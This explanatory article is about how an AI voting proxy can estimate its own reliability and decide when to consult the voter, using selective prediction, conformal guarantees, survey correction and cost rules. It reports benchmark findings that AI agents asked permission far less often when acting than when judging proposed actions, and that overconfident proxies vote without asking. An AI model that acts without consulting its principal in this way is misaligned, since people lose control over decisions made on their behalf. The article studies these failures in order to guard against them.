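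A simpler test puts the same question to one model in several forms. Ahnert and colleagues changed the order and labels of the answer options and measured how consistent the predictions were, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they forced their larger models to choose one option, agreement was 0.74. It fell to 0.27 when they used the models' internal probabilities for the first word of the reply. For the smallest models, agreement was only 0.18 with a forced choice. If reordering the options changes Ruth's predicted vote, the prediction depends on something other than her views, and the proxy should ask her.

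Reversing the question is particularly useful for a ballot measure. The model's estimates of the chance that Ruth would vote yes on "pause building" and on "let building continue" should add up to roughly 100%. If they are 80% and 60%, the model is leaning towards yes regardless of the content. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found this kind of lean in GPT-6 Luna, which is available both as a decision model and as an ordinary language model. Compared with real employees' answers, the decision model's were shifted towards agreement by 1.48 times the usual spread among people, and the ordinary language model's by 0.53 times. Reversing the question would also help catch a proxy that has misread what a yes vote does.

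Failing these tests is much more informative than passing them. Most decision models give the same output every time they get the same question, so repeating it reveals nothing. Ahnert and colleagues warn that perfect agreement may be a sign of overconfidence, because a short description of a person is rarely enough to determine how that person will vote. A model that always assumes the wrong side supports the pause will be wrong on every paraphrase of the question.

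### A rehearsal on Ruth's own answers

The proxy can also practise on a topic that is new to it but not to Ruth. Suppose that her 40 answers include ten on each of the four topics. The builder hides all ten answers on taxes, has the proxy predict them from the other 30, and then does the same for each of the other topics. The results might be:

| Hidden topic | Correct guesses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
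| Taxes | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Housing | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Policing | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Schools | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| All four | 28 of 40 | 70% |

In the earlier test, which hid ten answers at random, the proxy also learned from 30 answers and scored 90%, so the fall to 70% can't come from having fewer answers to learn from. The fall suggests how much the proxy had relied on Ruth's answers to similar questions, though some of it may be chance because the tests are so small. For the data-centre measure, 70% is a more realistic starting estimate than 90%.

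However, this estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only four topics. Ruth's accuracy figures range from 50% to 80%. If the four topics were a random sample of the topics she might face, and accuracy across topics followed a bell curve, accuracy on a fifth topic would have about an 80% chance of falling between 44% and 96%. Testing thousands of other voters in the same way would give more precise averages for taxes, housing, policing and schools, but would still cover only those four topics. To better estimate accuracy on new topics, a builder needs answers on more topics, even if each has fewer questions.

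How closely the hidden topic is related to the others also matters, as it did for whole populations in Jo's experiment. Ruth's housing result may be the best guide to the data-centre measure, since both concern what people are allowed to build. But her views on electricity may make the comparison useless.

The rehearsal is also too easy, because the builder can hide Ruth's answers on taxes but can't remove decades of argument about taxes from the language model's training text. That text may show which side usually supports a tax rise, but contain much less about who supports data centres. If the proxy also learns from other voters, the builder must hide their answers on taxes too, or the proxy will already have learned how tax questions divide people.

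Despite these limits, the builder can use a rehearsal to test the other warning signals. For each guess, the builder can record the proxy's confidence, the distance to the nearest past question and the disagreement between predictors. Ruth's rehearsal has 12 wrong guesses and 28 right ones, so there are 336 ways to pair a wrong guess with a right one. The builder can then see which signal ranks the wrong guess as more doubtful in the most pairs. The rehearsal also shows how reliable the proxy's confidence is on a hidden topic. If the proxy was at least 90% confident in 20 of the guesses and got only 15 of them right, the builder shouldn't let it act on a stated confidence of 90%. Using that record to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate takes further assumptions.

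### Replies from other voters

Unlike these signals, a small sample of real voters can provide new information about the measure, because their replies show how popular it is and which way it divides people.

The evidence that this information matters is fairly strong. *AI-Augmented Surveys* trained a model on decades of General Social Survey data. The model predicted answers well when other people had answered the same question in other years (retrodiction), but only modestly well on questions that nobody had answered.

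To estimate popularity, a builder can combine a few real replies with many predictions. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) recommends this for social surveys, with the real replies measuring the error in the predictions. Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *QuEst*, use a formula which, for a simple average, becomes

estimate = λP + (R − λp)

P is the average prediction for everyone, R is the average real reply in the sample, and p is the average prediction for the people in that sample. Suppose the county's proxies predict 60% support for the pause. The builder asks 100 randomly chosen voters. Their proxies had predicted 62% support, but only 50% say yes. With λ = 1, the estimate is 60 + (50 − 62) = 48%. The builder can lower λ when the predictions are poor, and with λ = 0 the estimate uses only the real replies.

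The correction fixes the county's total but doesn't show which side Ruth is on. To learn that, the builder also needs to compare the replies of people at different positions on the ideal-point model's line. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) similarly trains one part of its system on how often each answer occurs and another on which answers occur together.

Ruth's position was θ = 1, and the proxy couldn't tell whether b was 2 or −2. Let the measure have no general tilt, so that a = 0, and let the proxy begin by treating the two values of b as equally likely. A voter who is also at θ = 1 would say yes with probability 0.88 if b is 2 and 0.12 if b is −2. A yes from that voter therefore makes b = 2 about 7.4 times as likely relative to b = −2. In general, the odds in favour of b = 2 after several replies are

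exp(2 × (sum of θ for yes voters − sum of θ for no voters))

A reply from someone at θ = 0 changes nothing, and replies from people far from the middle count the most. The proxy then averages Ruth's chances under the two values, as before:

| Replies so far | Chance that b = 2 | Ruth's chance of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Yes from a voter at θ = 1 | 88% | 79% |
| Yes from another voter at θ = 1 | 98% | 87% |
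| Yes from a voter at θ = −1 | 88% | 79% |

After the second reply, a proxy with an 85% threshold would vote yes without asking Ruth, but after the third it would ask her, because the new reply fits b = −2 better. Her predicted chance of voting yes can't rise above 88%, however many consistent replies arrive, because that is the model's prediction when b is certainly 2.

Two replies are this informative only because the example allows just two values of b. A real measure could divide people weakly or be popular with both sides, so the builder needs a larger sample. Suppose that 45 of 50 voters at θ = 1 and 30 of 50 voters at θ = −1 support the pause. With those shares, 90% and 60%, a is about 1.3 and b is about 0.9, so the pause is popular overall and more popular on Ruth's side. If the shares were instead 55% and 45%, the gap could easily be due to chance. Even if it were real, Ruth's chance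 of voting yes would be only about 55%, so the proxy should ask her.

In a test on individual opinions, Blair and colleagues used people's votes on a topic to find which parts of an embedding were related to agreement on that topic, and ignored the rest. In one example, the ordinary embedding scored a statement as more similar to one with the opposite opinion (0.87) than to one with the same opinion (0.82). After the adjustment, the scores were −0.74 for the opposite opinion and 0.99 for the same opinion. Across their data, this method predicted preferences better than retraining the embedding model on artificial examples where wording and opinion conflict.

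The sample has to resemble the people whose votes the proxies will predict. If the first 100 users to reply are those most angry about data centres, the pause will look more popular than it is. Respondents should also read the actual ballot text, and do so shortly before the vote, since opinion on data centres shifted by 12 points within months in 2026. The replies can only show patterns that Ruth shares with other voters. If she supports the pause for a reason particular to her, such as a planned site beside her house, a thousand replies from the rest of the county could make the proxy more confident in the wrong answer.

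## What error rate can a proxy promise?

A builder can have the proxy vote only when it is likely to be right, since it can't be right every time. Machine-learning researchers call this selective prediction. The proxy gives each guess a confidence score, votes if the score reaches a fixed threshold, and asks Ruth otherwise. The score can come from the model's own probability or from another warning signal.

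Two numbers describe how such a proxy performs. Coverage is the share of questions on which it votes alone, so the consultation rate is whatever remains. Risk is the share of those votes that are wrong. Suppose a proxy guesses Ruth's vote on 100 measures and gets 18 wrong, mostly where its confidence was low:

| Threshold | Votes alone | Wrong votes | Risk | Asks Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | 1 | 3% | 70 |
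| 85% | 55 | 4 | 7% | 45 |
| 75% | 75 | 8 | 11% | 25 |
| 60% | 90 | 13 | 14% | 10 |
| None | 100 | 18 | 18% | 0 |

An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the consultation rate. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about, so a fair comparison requires both models to answer the same share of questions.

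Zhang and colleagues also split risk into its sources. For a proxy that only filters its own guesses, their formula reduces to

risk = (e − aw) / (1 − a)

Here e is the error rate if the proxy never asks, a is the consultation rate, and w is the share of referred questions that the proxy would have got wrong. At the 85% threshold, e is 0.18, a is 0.45 and w is 14/45, which gives 0.04/0.55, or 7%. So a builder can reduce risk by improving the guesses or by choosing better which questions to refer.

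In tests on factual questions, models trained to decline questions did better than ordinary models that withheld answers below a confidence threshold, but mainly because the training had improved their answers. With a good measure of confidence, the ordinary models were just as good at choosing which answers to withhold. That favours a separate threshold for a voting proxy, since Ruth could then change how often it asks her without anyone retraining the model.

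### Adding unfamiliar questions

A confidence threshold that works on familiar questions can fail on unfamiliar ones. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a language model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on questions drawn half from the same dataset and half from others, such as one about news stories. When the model's confidence was 60%, it was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions and 45% of the time on unfamiliar ones. A builder who had checked only familiar questions would expect about 80% of those guesses to be right, but if half of them were on unfamiliar questions, only about 62% would be.

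The model could answer only 48% of the questions in the mixture while keeping 80% of its answers right. Kamath and colleagues then trained a second, much simpler program to estimate whether the model's answer was right, using familiar questions and one unfamiliar dataset other than the one in the test. With this program, the model could answer 56% of the questions at the same accuracy, while a perfect selector would have allowed 75%. The program helped most when the unfamiliar dataset used to train it resembled the one in the test. Ruth's builder could train a similar program on rehearsals with hidden topics, but its value for the data-centre measure would depend on how much that measure resembles taxes, housing, policing or schools.

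The language model in that experiment is now very old, but the problem remains. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested decision models, which return a probability for each option, on tasks that differed from those used to set the confidence threshold for answering. The threshold was meant to keep the error rate among the answers given to at most 10%, with a statistical safety margin. When the model's top probability was used as its confidence, the error rate exceeded 10% in 5 to 15 of 27 tests. When confidence was a score learned from several signals, including the gap between the two most likely options, the error rate exceeded 10% in 3 to 5 tests. Applying a stricter threshold to questions that looked unfamiliar made little further difference. These tasks involved sorting texts and answering factual questions, so the counts may be different for votes.

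### Turning past errors into a guarantee

Split conformal prediction chooses a cut-off with a mathematical guarantee. It is one of a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s. Suppose Ruth's proxy learns from 21 of her 40 answers and the builder holds back the other 19. For each held-back question, the builder calculates an error score of 1 minus the probability that the proxy gave to Ruth's real answer. If the proxy gave yes a 70% chance, the score is 0.3 if she said yes and 0.7 if she said no. For a 10% target, the builder sorts the 19 scores and takes the 18th smallest as the cut-off.

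On a new measure, the builder works out the score that each possible answer would have. An answer passes if its score is no higher than the cut-off. The proxy votes if exactly one answer passes and asks if both or neither do. With a cut-off of 0.70, this gives:

| Proxy's chance of yes | Score for yes | Score for no | What passes | What the proxy does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.12 | 0.88 | Yes | Votes yes |
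| 60% | 0.40 | 0.60 | Both | Asks Ruth |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | No | Votes no |

A more accurate proxy would have a lower cut-off. If the cut-off were 0.40, the proxy would vote yes when it gave yes a 60% chance. At 50%, both answers would score 0.50, which is above the cut-off, so the proxy would ask the person.

The reason for choosing the 18th score is simple. If the new question comes from the same mix as the 19 old ones, the score of Ruth's real answer is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the 18 smallest, in which case her real answer passes. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give the general proof. With n held-back answers and a target of α, the builder takes the score in position

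k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With eight held-back answers and a 10% target, the cut-off would have to be the ninth-smallest score, because (8 + 1) × 0.9 is 8.1, which rounds up to 9. There are only eight scores, so every answer passes and the proxy must always ask. A 10% target therefore needs at least nine held-back answers, and with exactly nine, the cut-off is the largest score. A 5% target needs at least 19 held-back answers, and a 2% target needs at least 49, which is more than Ruth has given altogether.

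The proof holds however good or bad the language model is. If a proxy gives yes a 50% chance on every question, both answers always score 0.50 and pass, so the proxy always asks the person. The guarantee holds for this proxy even though it is useless. A conformal guarantee therefore doesn't show that a proxy predicts well.

### What the 90% refers to

The 90% is an average over questions that come from the same mix as the old ones. Suppose Ruth's questions are split equally among the four topics. The method could exclude her real answer 3% of the time on taxes, policing and schools, and 31% of the time on housing, and its average error rate would still be 10%.

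It is also an average over the luck of which answers the builder holds back. With only 19 scores, the 18th can easily be too low. If many voters had proxies set up like Ruth's, the share whose cut-off would exclude the real answer more than 20% of the time is

0.8¹⁹ + 19 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁸ ≈ 0.08

or about one voter in twelve.

Without further assumptions, no useful method can give Ruth a 90% guarantee for the particular measure in front of her, though she would probably prefer that kind. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that a method for predicting a number, if it had such a guarantee for every possible case, would have to return infinitely wide ranges on average. For a yes/no vote, the equivalent is a proxy that asks about most measures, including easy ones.

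The 10% also refers to all questions, including those on which the proxy asks. Suppose both answers pass on 50 of 100 measures, so the proxy asks Ruth about those and votes on the other 50. Her real answer always passes when both do, so all ten expected misses fall among the 50 votes. The proxy has met its 10% target, but 20% of the votes it cast are wrong. If it asked about 80 measures, as many as half of its 20 votes could be wrong. These error rates are lower if some misses occur when neither answer passes, because the proxy then asks instead of voting wrongly.

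A guarantee about the votes actually cast requires a different calculation. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) measures the error rate above each possible threshold on held-back data and calculates an upper limit on that rate, allowing for the small sample. It then picks the most permissive threshold whose upper limit meets the target. Saeed and colleagues used a similar method to get their safety margin.

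Ruth's 19 held-back answers are too few to support such a guarantee, even if the proxy gets them all right. A proxy with a true error rate of 10% would get 22 votes in a row right about 10% of the time (0.9²² ≈ 0.098). So to be 90% confident that the error rate is below 10%, the builder needs at least 22 held-back questions on which the proxy would have voted, with no mistakes. If the proxy makes one mistake, the builder needs at least 38.

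In tests by Saeed and colleagues, models answered only if exactly one option passed a conformal cut-off. The error rate among their answers exceeded 10% in 9 to 14 of the 27 tests. Some of those failures may reflect the weaker of the two guarantees, and others may reflect the change in the questions.

### A known change in the mix

Even the average guarantee can fail when the questions change subject. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) set cut-offs for 16 language models using exam questions on one subject and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. The right answer was supposed to pass the cut-off 90% of the time. Every model fell well below that target on some pairs, and several missed it on more than half of the pairs, though sometimes only slightly.

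If the builder knows how the mix of questions will change, weighted conformal prediction can restore the guarantee. It weights each old score by its question type's share of the new mix divided by that type's share of the old one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates the method with two groups whose shares change. Suppose, similarly, that 75% of Ruth's old questions concerned taxes and 25% housing, and that next year's ballots will be split equally between the two. Each old score on taxes then gets a weight of 0.50/0.75, or 2/3, and each score on housing gets 0.50/0.25, or 2.

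If the 19 held-back answers include 15 on taxes and four on housing, their weights add up to 18. A new housing question also gets a weight of 2, bringing the total to 20. The builder doesn't yet know the new question's score, so they treat it as infinitely high. The cut-off is the smallest score at which the running total of the weights, added from the lowest score up, reaches 18, which is 90% of 20. It takes all 19 answers' weights to reach 18, so the cut-off is the largest of their scores.

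Now suppose 90% of next year's measures will concern housing. The weight of a tax score falls to 0.13 and that of a housing score rises to 3.6. The new housing question now makes up 18% of the total weight and the old scores only 82%. The running total of the old scores can't reach 90%, so both answers pass and the proxy asks. In general, the proxy must ask whenever the new question's share of the total weight exceeds the target error.

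Weighting also reduces the amount of useful data. By a rule of thumb that Tibshirani and colleagues use, the effective number of old answers is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

This gives about 14 for the equal split and 5 for the ballots dominated by housing, although Ruth's builder held back 19 answers in both cases.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections in an airflow. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal ranges contained the true value 90.2% of the time when the mix of cases stayed the same, but only 82.2% after it changed. Using the exact weights raised this to 90.8%, and using weights estimated from the new cases raised it to 91.0%. Weights are much easier to estimate for these data, which had only five input variables, than for the text of a ballot measure.

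The method can't extend to a new issue such as data centres. They have a share of zero in Ruth's old questions, so the formula for their weight divides by zero. *KMM-CP* (2026) states formally that any kind of question that can arise in use must also have been possible in the calibration data, the held-back answers that set the cut-off. The method also assumes that Ruth answers each kind of question as she did before, so it fails if she has changed her mind about school levies. Kinds of question that are rare in the old data cause trouble too. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), one group has a weight of 21, and some mathematical bounds then treat the calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller.

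A builder could try to avoid the division by zero by using similarity in wording instead of fixed topics. Lin and colleagues did this with embeddings, giving more weight to old questions that resembled the new subject. The right answer then passed more often, but more wrong answers passed too. Lin and colleagues warn that under a large shift the ordinary weighted method can let every answer pass, so they limit the new question's weight. Letting every answer pass is useless in an exam, but a voting proxy would then ask Ruth, as she would want on an unfamiliar measure. Limiting the weight could make her proxy vote when it should have asked.

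The approach also relies on similar texts producing similar errors. Blair and colleagues found that embeddings often place an opinion closer to its reversal than to a paraphrase, so a measure with familiar wording may get a cut-off that doesn't suit it.

### Pooling voters

Most voters will have too few past answers for a strict error target, so a builder may want to combine the proxies' errors across voters. If the builder holds back 19 answers from each of 1,000 voters, that gives 19,000 error scores, far more than the 99 needed for a 1% target.

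However, the guarantee then applies to a randomly chosen voter, and Ruth may be unlike most of them. Suppose the method excludes the real answer 5% of the time for four-fifths of voters and 30% of the time for the rest, whose views are less common:

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

The builder has met the 10% target, but the proxies of people with unusual views make six times as many errors as everyone else's. Saeed and colleagues cite recent studies in which a method kept errors within the limit for a whole population but not for every group. Using a separate cut-off for each group helps if the builder knows which groups matter and has enough answers from each. Party or age may be easy to record, but the voters whose proxies fail most often may share no trait the builder has measured.

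As with the rehearsals, adding voters doesn't add topics, so the 19,000 scores provide little evidence about how the proxies will do on a data-centre measure unlike the old questions. The builder can instead ask 100 randomly chosen voters how they would vote on the data-centre pause. Comparing their replies with their proxies' predictions gives 100 error scores, and the builder takes the 91st smallest as the cut-off. For the remaining voters, the real answer will pass at least 90% of the time on average, because those voters resemble the random sample. If the proxies are bad at predicting views on data centres, the cut-off will be high and most of them will ask.

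If the proxies also learn from some of the replies, the builder has to use different replies to set the cut-off. The guarantee still applies to the average over all voters' answers, so it doesn't promise an error rate for Ruth in particular or for only the votes the proxies cast.

### Correct totals and wrong votes

A county that wants to know only the total can use the same 100 replies to correct its proxies' predictions. This method, called prediction-powered inference, turned a predicted 60% for the pause into an estimate of 48% in the earlier example. The average error in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the average error in the county, so the corrected total is right on average, however biased the proxies are. Any one estimate can still be too high or too low by chance.

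The gain over an ordinary poll depends on how well the proxies distinguish one voter from another. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, give the largest possible reduction in the variance of the estimate as

ρ² / (1 + n/N)

where ρ is the correlation between people's predicted and real answers, n is the number of real answers and N is the number of people for whom the builder has only predictions. For a measure that splits both voters and predictions evenly, a proxy that is right with probability A has a correlation of 2A − 1. With 100 real answers and 10,000 further predictions, the best possible gains are:

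| Proxies' accuracy | Correlation | The 100 real answers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 104 answers |
| 70% | 0.4 | 119 answers |
| 80% | 0.6 | 155 answers |
| 90% | 0.8 | 273 answers |

On a new issue, the proxies' accuracy may be closer to 60% than 90%, in which case the county might do almost as well by ignoring them and counting the 100 replies.

In a test using the Twin-2K-500 dataset, Wang and colleagues found that digital twins captured very little of how individuals differ. Across 12 comparisons from behavioural experiments, the median correlation between people and their twins was 0.028, after removing the average difference between experimental conditions. At that level, even unlimited predictions would reduce the variance by less than 0.1%. This result is a reason for caution, but it doesn't estimate how well proxies would predict votes on ballot measures, because policy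 views may be easier to predict than reactions in such experiments.

The results for QuEst, which extends this correction beyond averages, are more encouraging. Deng and colleagues tested it on OpinionQA, a public-opinion dataset, by combining 2,000 answers from the language model Llama-3.1-70B with between 100 and 1,000 real ones. They estimated the average opinion of the middle half of the population, leaving out the quarter at each end of the scale. QuEst was more accurate than either source alone and gave narrower margins of error than the real answers alone. It helped most when real answers were scarce, and with about 1,000 of them an ordinary poll did nearly as well. QuEst also adjusts the weight given to the predictions, so in large samples poor predictions can't make it less precise than the real answers alone.

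None of this corrects an individual vote. Wang and colleagues point out that shuffling the predictions among people would leave the total unchanged. In an experiment on how the wording of a choice affects decisions, the twins' average effect was fairly close to the human one, at 0.94 on a standard scale against 0.76 for people. But the correlation between the twins' responses and those of the individual people was only 0.003.

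Suppose the proxies of 100,000 voters predict 60,000 yes votes and the corrected estimate is 48,000. If the estimate is right, at least 12,000 proxies would wrongly vote yes, but the correction doesn't show which ones. The builder could make the total match by switching the 12,000 least confident yes votes to no, but some of those votes, possibly including Ruth's, would have been right before the switch.

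## When should the proxy ask the voter, and what should it ask?

So far, Ruth's proxy has asked her whenever its confidence fell below a fixed threshold, such as 85%. This treats every measure as equally important, but she might not mind a wrong vote on a park's name and be angry for months about one on the data-centre pause. A better rule weighs the harm of a wrong vote against the inconvenience of asking her.

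### Weighing a wrong vote against an interruption

Let p be the probability that the proxy's guess is right, V the cost to Ruth of a wrong vote and c the cost of interrupting her. Both costs can be in minutes, with V being the amount of her time she would give up to prevent the wrong vote. If the proxy votes alone, the expected cost is (1 − p)V. If it asks and she answers, the cost is c. It should therefore ask when

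(1 − p)V > c

With an interruption worth 2 minutes, the rule gives:

| Confidence | Cost of a wrong vote | Expected cost of voting alone | What the proxy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 5 minutes | 0.6 minutes | Votes |
| 88% | 100 minutes | 12 minutes | Asks |
| 50% | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | Asks |

Under this rule, the proxy asks when its confidence is below 1 − c/V, so the threshold rises with the stakes. It is 60% for the five-minute vote and 98% for the 100-minute one, and the fixed 85% is right only for votes worth about 13 minutes. The proxy never asks Ruth about votes worth less than 4 minutes, because even a random guess would be wrong only half the time, for an expected loss of less than the 2 minutes a question takes.

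One vote in a county of 100,000 almost never decides the result, so V mostly reflects how much Ruth minds her proxy casting a vote she disagrees with. But if 20,000 proxies make the same mistake, the wrong side can win, even though each proxy may have been right to save its owner two minutes by not asking. A county that cares about the result therefore has reason to want proxies to ask more questions than voters would choose for themselves.

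The rule also assumes that Ruth's reply is correct. If she answers in haste and gives the opposite of her settled view one time in ten, asking at 88% confidence cuts the chance of a wrong vote only from 12% to 10%. Even on the 100-minute measure, that saves just 2 minutes, which is as long as the question takes.

### When the confidence is wrong

The rule can fail when the proxy is overconfident, because it relies on the proxy's own estimate of p. The proxy that assumed it had the two sides of the data-centre issue the right way round reported 88% when it should have reported 50%. If Ruth would lose 15 minutes from a wrong vote, this proxy calculates an expected loss of 0.12 × 15 = 1.8 minutes and votes without asking her. The correct figure is 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 minutes, nearly four times as long as asking her would take.

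The higher the stakes, the more confident the proxy must be to act without asking, and very high confidence is hard for a builder to check. For a vote worth 1,000 minutes, the proxy may act alone only if it is at least 99.8% confident. To be 90% confident that the proxy's error rate is below 0.2%, the builder would need to see about 1,150 correct guesses in a row, but Ruth has answered only 40 questions. The proxy should therefore ask her about the few measures she cares about most.

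For other measures, the builder can replace the proxy's stated confidence with its accuracy in a rehearsal on hidden topics. The proxy was 70% accurate in Ruth's rehearsal, so the expected loss on the 15-minute vote becomes 4.5 minutes and the proxy asks her.

Ruth can also limit which subjects the proxy votes on. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) works out when it is rational to hand decisions to an agent whose beliefs and values may differ from one's own. Handing over every possible decision requires total trust, even if the agent shares the person's values. Total trust means that whenever Ruth learns that the proxy expects an option to be worth at least some amount, she expects at least that much herself. She can't trust the proxy in this way if she knows that its 88% should sometimes be 50%. Herrmann and colleagues prove that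 if their values may differ too, handing over every decision also requires near-perfect agreement on values.

Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. The person delegates if the total expected harm from the agent's mistakes, across the decisions likely to arise, is no greater than from her own. Suppose Ruth is voting in a hurry on ten measures. She would make one mistake, as bad for her as losing 100 minutes, while the proxy would make two, each as bad as losing 5 minutes. She should let the proxy vote, even though it would make twice as many mistakes.

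The agent needn't be well calibrated either. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain when rain is certain and 40% when it is certain to stay dry. Someone who has no idea whether it will rain does well to let this forecaster handle any simple bet on rain. A proxy whose probabilities are too close to 50%, but usually on the right side of it, could likewise be useful to Ruth on school levies, and she could still decide on data centres herself.

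This work is theoretical and includes no experiments on voters. It assumes that the person and the agent both have consistent probabilities and values, though Herrmann and colleagues accept that people and AI systems rarely do. They also warn that trial and error becomes a worse way to learn whom to trust as the stakes rise.

### Who decides what is important?

In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, proposed that a personal voting agent ask its owner when it is unsure how they would vote and the issue is important. The cost rule also uses uncertainty and importance, but a very high value of one can make up for a low value of the other.

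A builder could apply Buterin's version with fixed cut-offs, counting the proxy as unsure below 85% and an issue as important above 30 minutes. At 50% confidence on the five-minute measure, the proxy would vote because the issue is minor. The cost rule would ask, but asking would save only half a minute on balance. At 88% on the 100-minute measure, the proxy would vote because it isn't unsure, even though the expected loss is 12 minutes. The builder could fix this by requiring more confidence on more important issues, as the cost rule does. Still, Ruth can follow Buterin's wording without deciding how many minutes each vote is worth to her.

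Both rules depend on someone's judgement of importance. If the proxy makes that judgement, it must predict a second quantity on an unfamiliar question, and Ruth's 40 answers are no better a guide to how much she cares about data centres than to which side she is on. Suppose it estimates V at 5 minutes, but the true figure is 100 because a site is planned beside her house. At 88% confidence, it calculates a loss of 0.6 minutes instead of 12 and votes without asking. Even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated, the result is as bad as a confident error.

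The company that runs the proxy is a poor judge too, since it may want to advertise how rarely it bothers people. Ruth could rank subjects herself, but her list can't cover issues nobody has raised yet. A cautious default is to treat unranked subjects as important until she says otherwise. She would get a few extra questions at first, and each one can include a box for how much the issue matters to her.

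### Do current agents ask when they should?

Evidence on how well language models judge stakes comes from everyday tasks rather than voting. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios about tasks such as deleting files, moving meetings and buying things. In each scenario, a model could act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Some scenarios came in pairs that differed in one respect, such as how costly a mistake would be.

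Raising the stakes reduced how often models acted by 0 to 65 percentage points, depending on the model. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the human annotators more often than any other model, yet how often it acted didn't change on any of the 12 pairs about stakes. These figures are rough because some pairs accidentally changed something besides the stakes. When Pochampally set those pairs aside, the effect fell from 41.7 to 12 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8. If Ruth's proxy relies on a model alone to judge importance, how often it asks her may depend more on which model it uses than on what she cares about.

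All ten models also asked permission less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. In 48 of the scenarios, Pochampally first showed each model a proposed action and asked what it should do, then gave it the same scenario as a task to carry out with simulated tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but only 4.2% of the tasks, and Gemini 3.6 Flash went from 40.0% to 6.7%. The experiment can't show what caused the drop, because the tasks differed from the judgements in several ways. For example, the task instructions never mentioned permission. But a builder who tests a voting proxy by describing a measure and asking whether it would consult the voter may greatly overestimate how often it will do so on election day.

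When a written rule settled what to do, the results were much better, and the three models Pochampally tested this way scored between 97.3% and 100%. That is a good reason to spell out the ask-or-vote rule instead of telling the model to use its discretion. A builder can also have ordinary program code compare (1 − p)V with c, so that the language model only supplies the estimates. The human benchmark is shaky because it relies on labels from three computer-science students who often disagreed, but the drop between judging and acting doesn't depend on those labels.

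### Choosing the question that teaches the most

The most direct question is how the voter would vote on the measure. If the proxy may ask only a few questions before a long ballot, it can do better by asking about something that bears on several measures. Statisticians compare questions by expected information gain, which is how much an answer should reduce uncertainty on average.

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a yes/no vote with a probability p of yes, it is

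H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy measures how uncertain the proxy is about the voter's view. For a yes-or-no policy question, it is 1 bit when the proxy puts the probability of yes at 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0 when the answer is certain. The expected information gain from asking the voter a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the possible answers.

Suppose Ruth's chance of supporting the pause is 50%. The proxy might ask whether the county should be able to stop a large project that meets all the existing rules. If a yes would raise her chance to 90%, and an equally likely no would lower it to 10%, the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Asking her directly about the pause would gain the full bit. Another question about building flats would gain almost nothing, because her earlier answers already show what she would say. A question about Sunday opening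 at the library wouldn't help either, even if her answer were hard to predict, because it has no bearing on the pause.

Now let the ballot contain four measures on large projects: the pause, a quarry, a warehouse park and a power line. A wrong vote on any of them would cost Ruth 10 minutes, and the proxy's guess on each is no better than a coin toss. Her answer on the principle would let it predict each vote with 90% accuracy. Her answer on the pause alone would let it predict each of the others with 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% accuracy. The costs in minutes are then:

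| What the proxy asks about | Interruptions | Expected cost of wrong votes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| All four measures | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| The pause only | 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| The principle | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Asking about the principle is best here, but if the principle predicted Ruth's votes with less than 85% accuracy, asking her about all four measures would be better. Asking about the principle also makes the proxy rely more on one reply, so if she misread the principle, all four votes could be wrong.

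A confident error can also lead the proxy to ask the wrong question, because the proxy calculates the gain from its own probabilities. If it is wrongly 98% sure of Ruth's view on the pause, it calculates that even asking her directly would gain only 0.14 bits, so it asks about something else.

### Teaching a model to interview people

Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) built a system that picks questions this way, described in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*. They trained a small Llama model on many people's survey answers, in shuffled order, so that it learned to predict each of a person's answers from the others. For a new person, the model simulates possible replies to each candidate question and calculates how much each reply would reduce its uncertainty about the answers it has to predict. The system asks the most informative question, adds the person's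 reply to the record and repeats the process.

One test used OpinionQA, which contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions on political issues. In each of 10,000 trials, the system could choose from 20 questions to ask and had to predict one person's answers to five others. It predicted them better than an untrained model given random questions, and better than a system that chose questions worded similarly to those five. Its confidence also stayed close to its accuracy as replies came in.

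Choosing questions carefully, rather than at random, improved accuracy most for unusual opinions. The percentage gain was about five times as large for answers that fewer than 30% of people gave as for answers in general. Good questions would therefore help a proxy most when Ruth disagrees with her neighbours.

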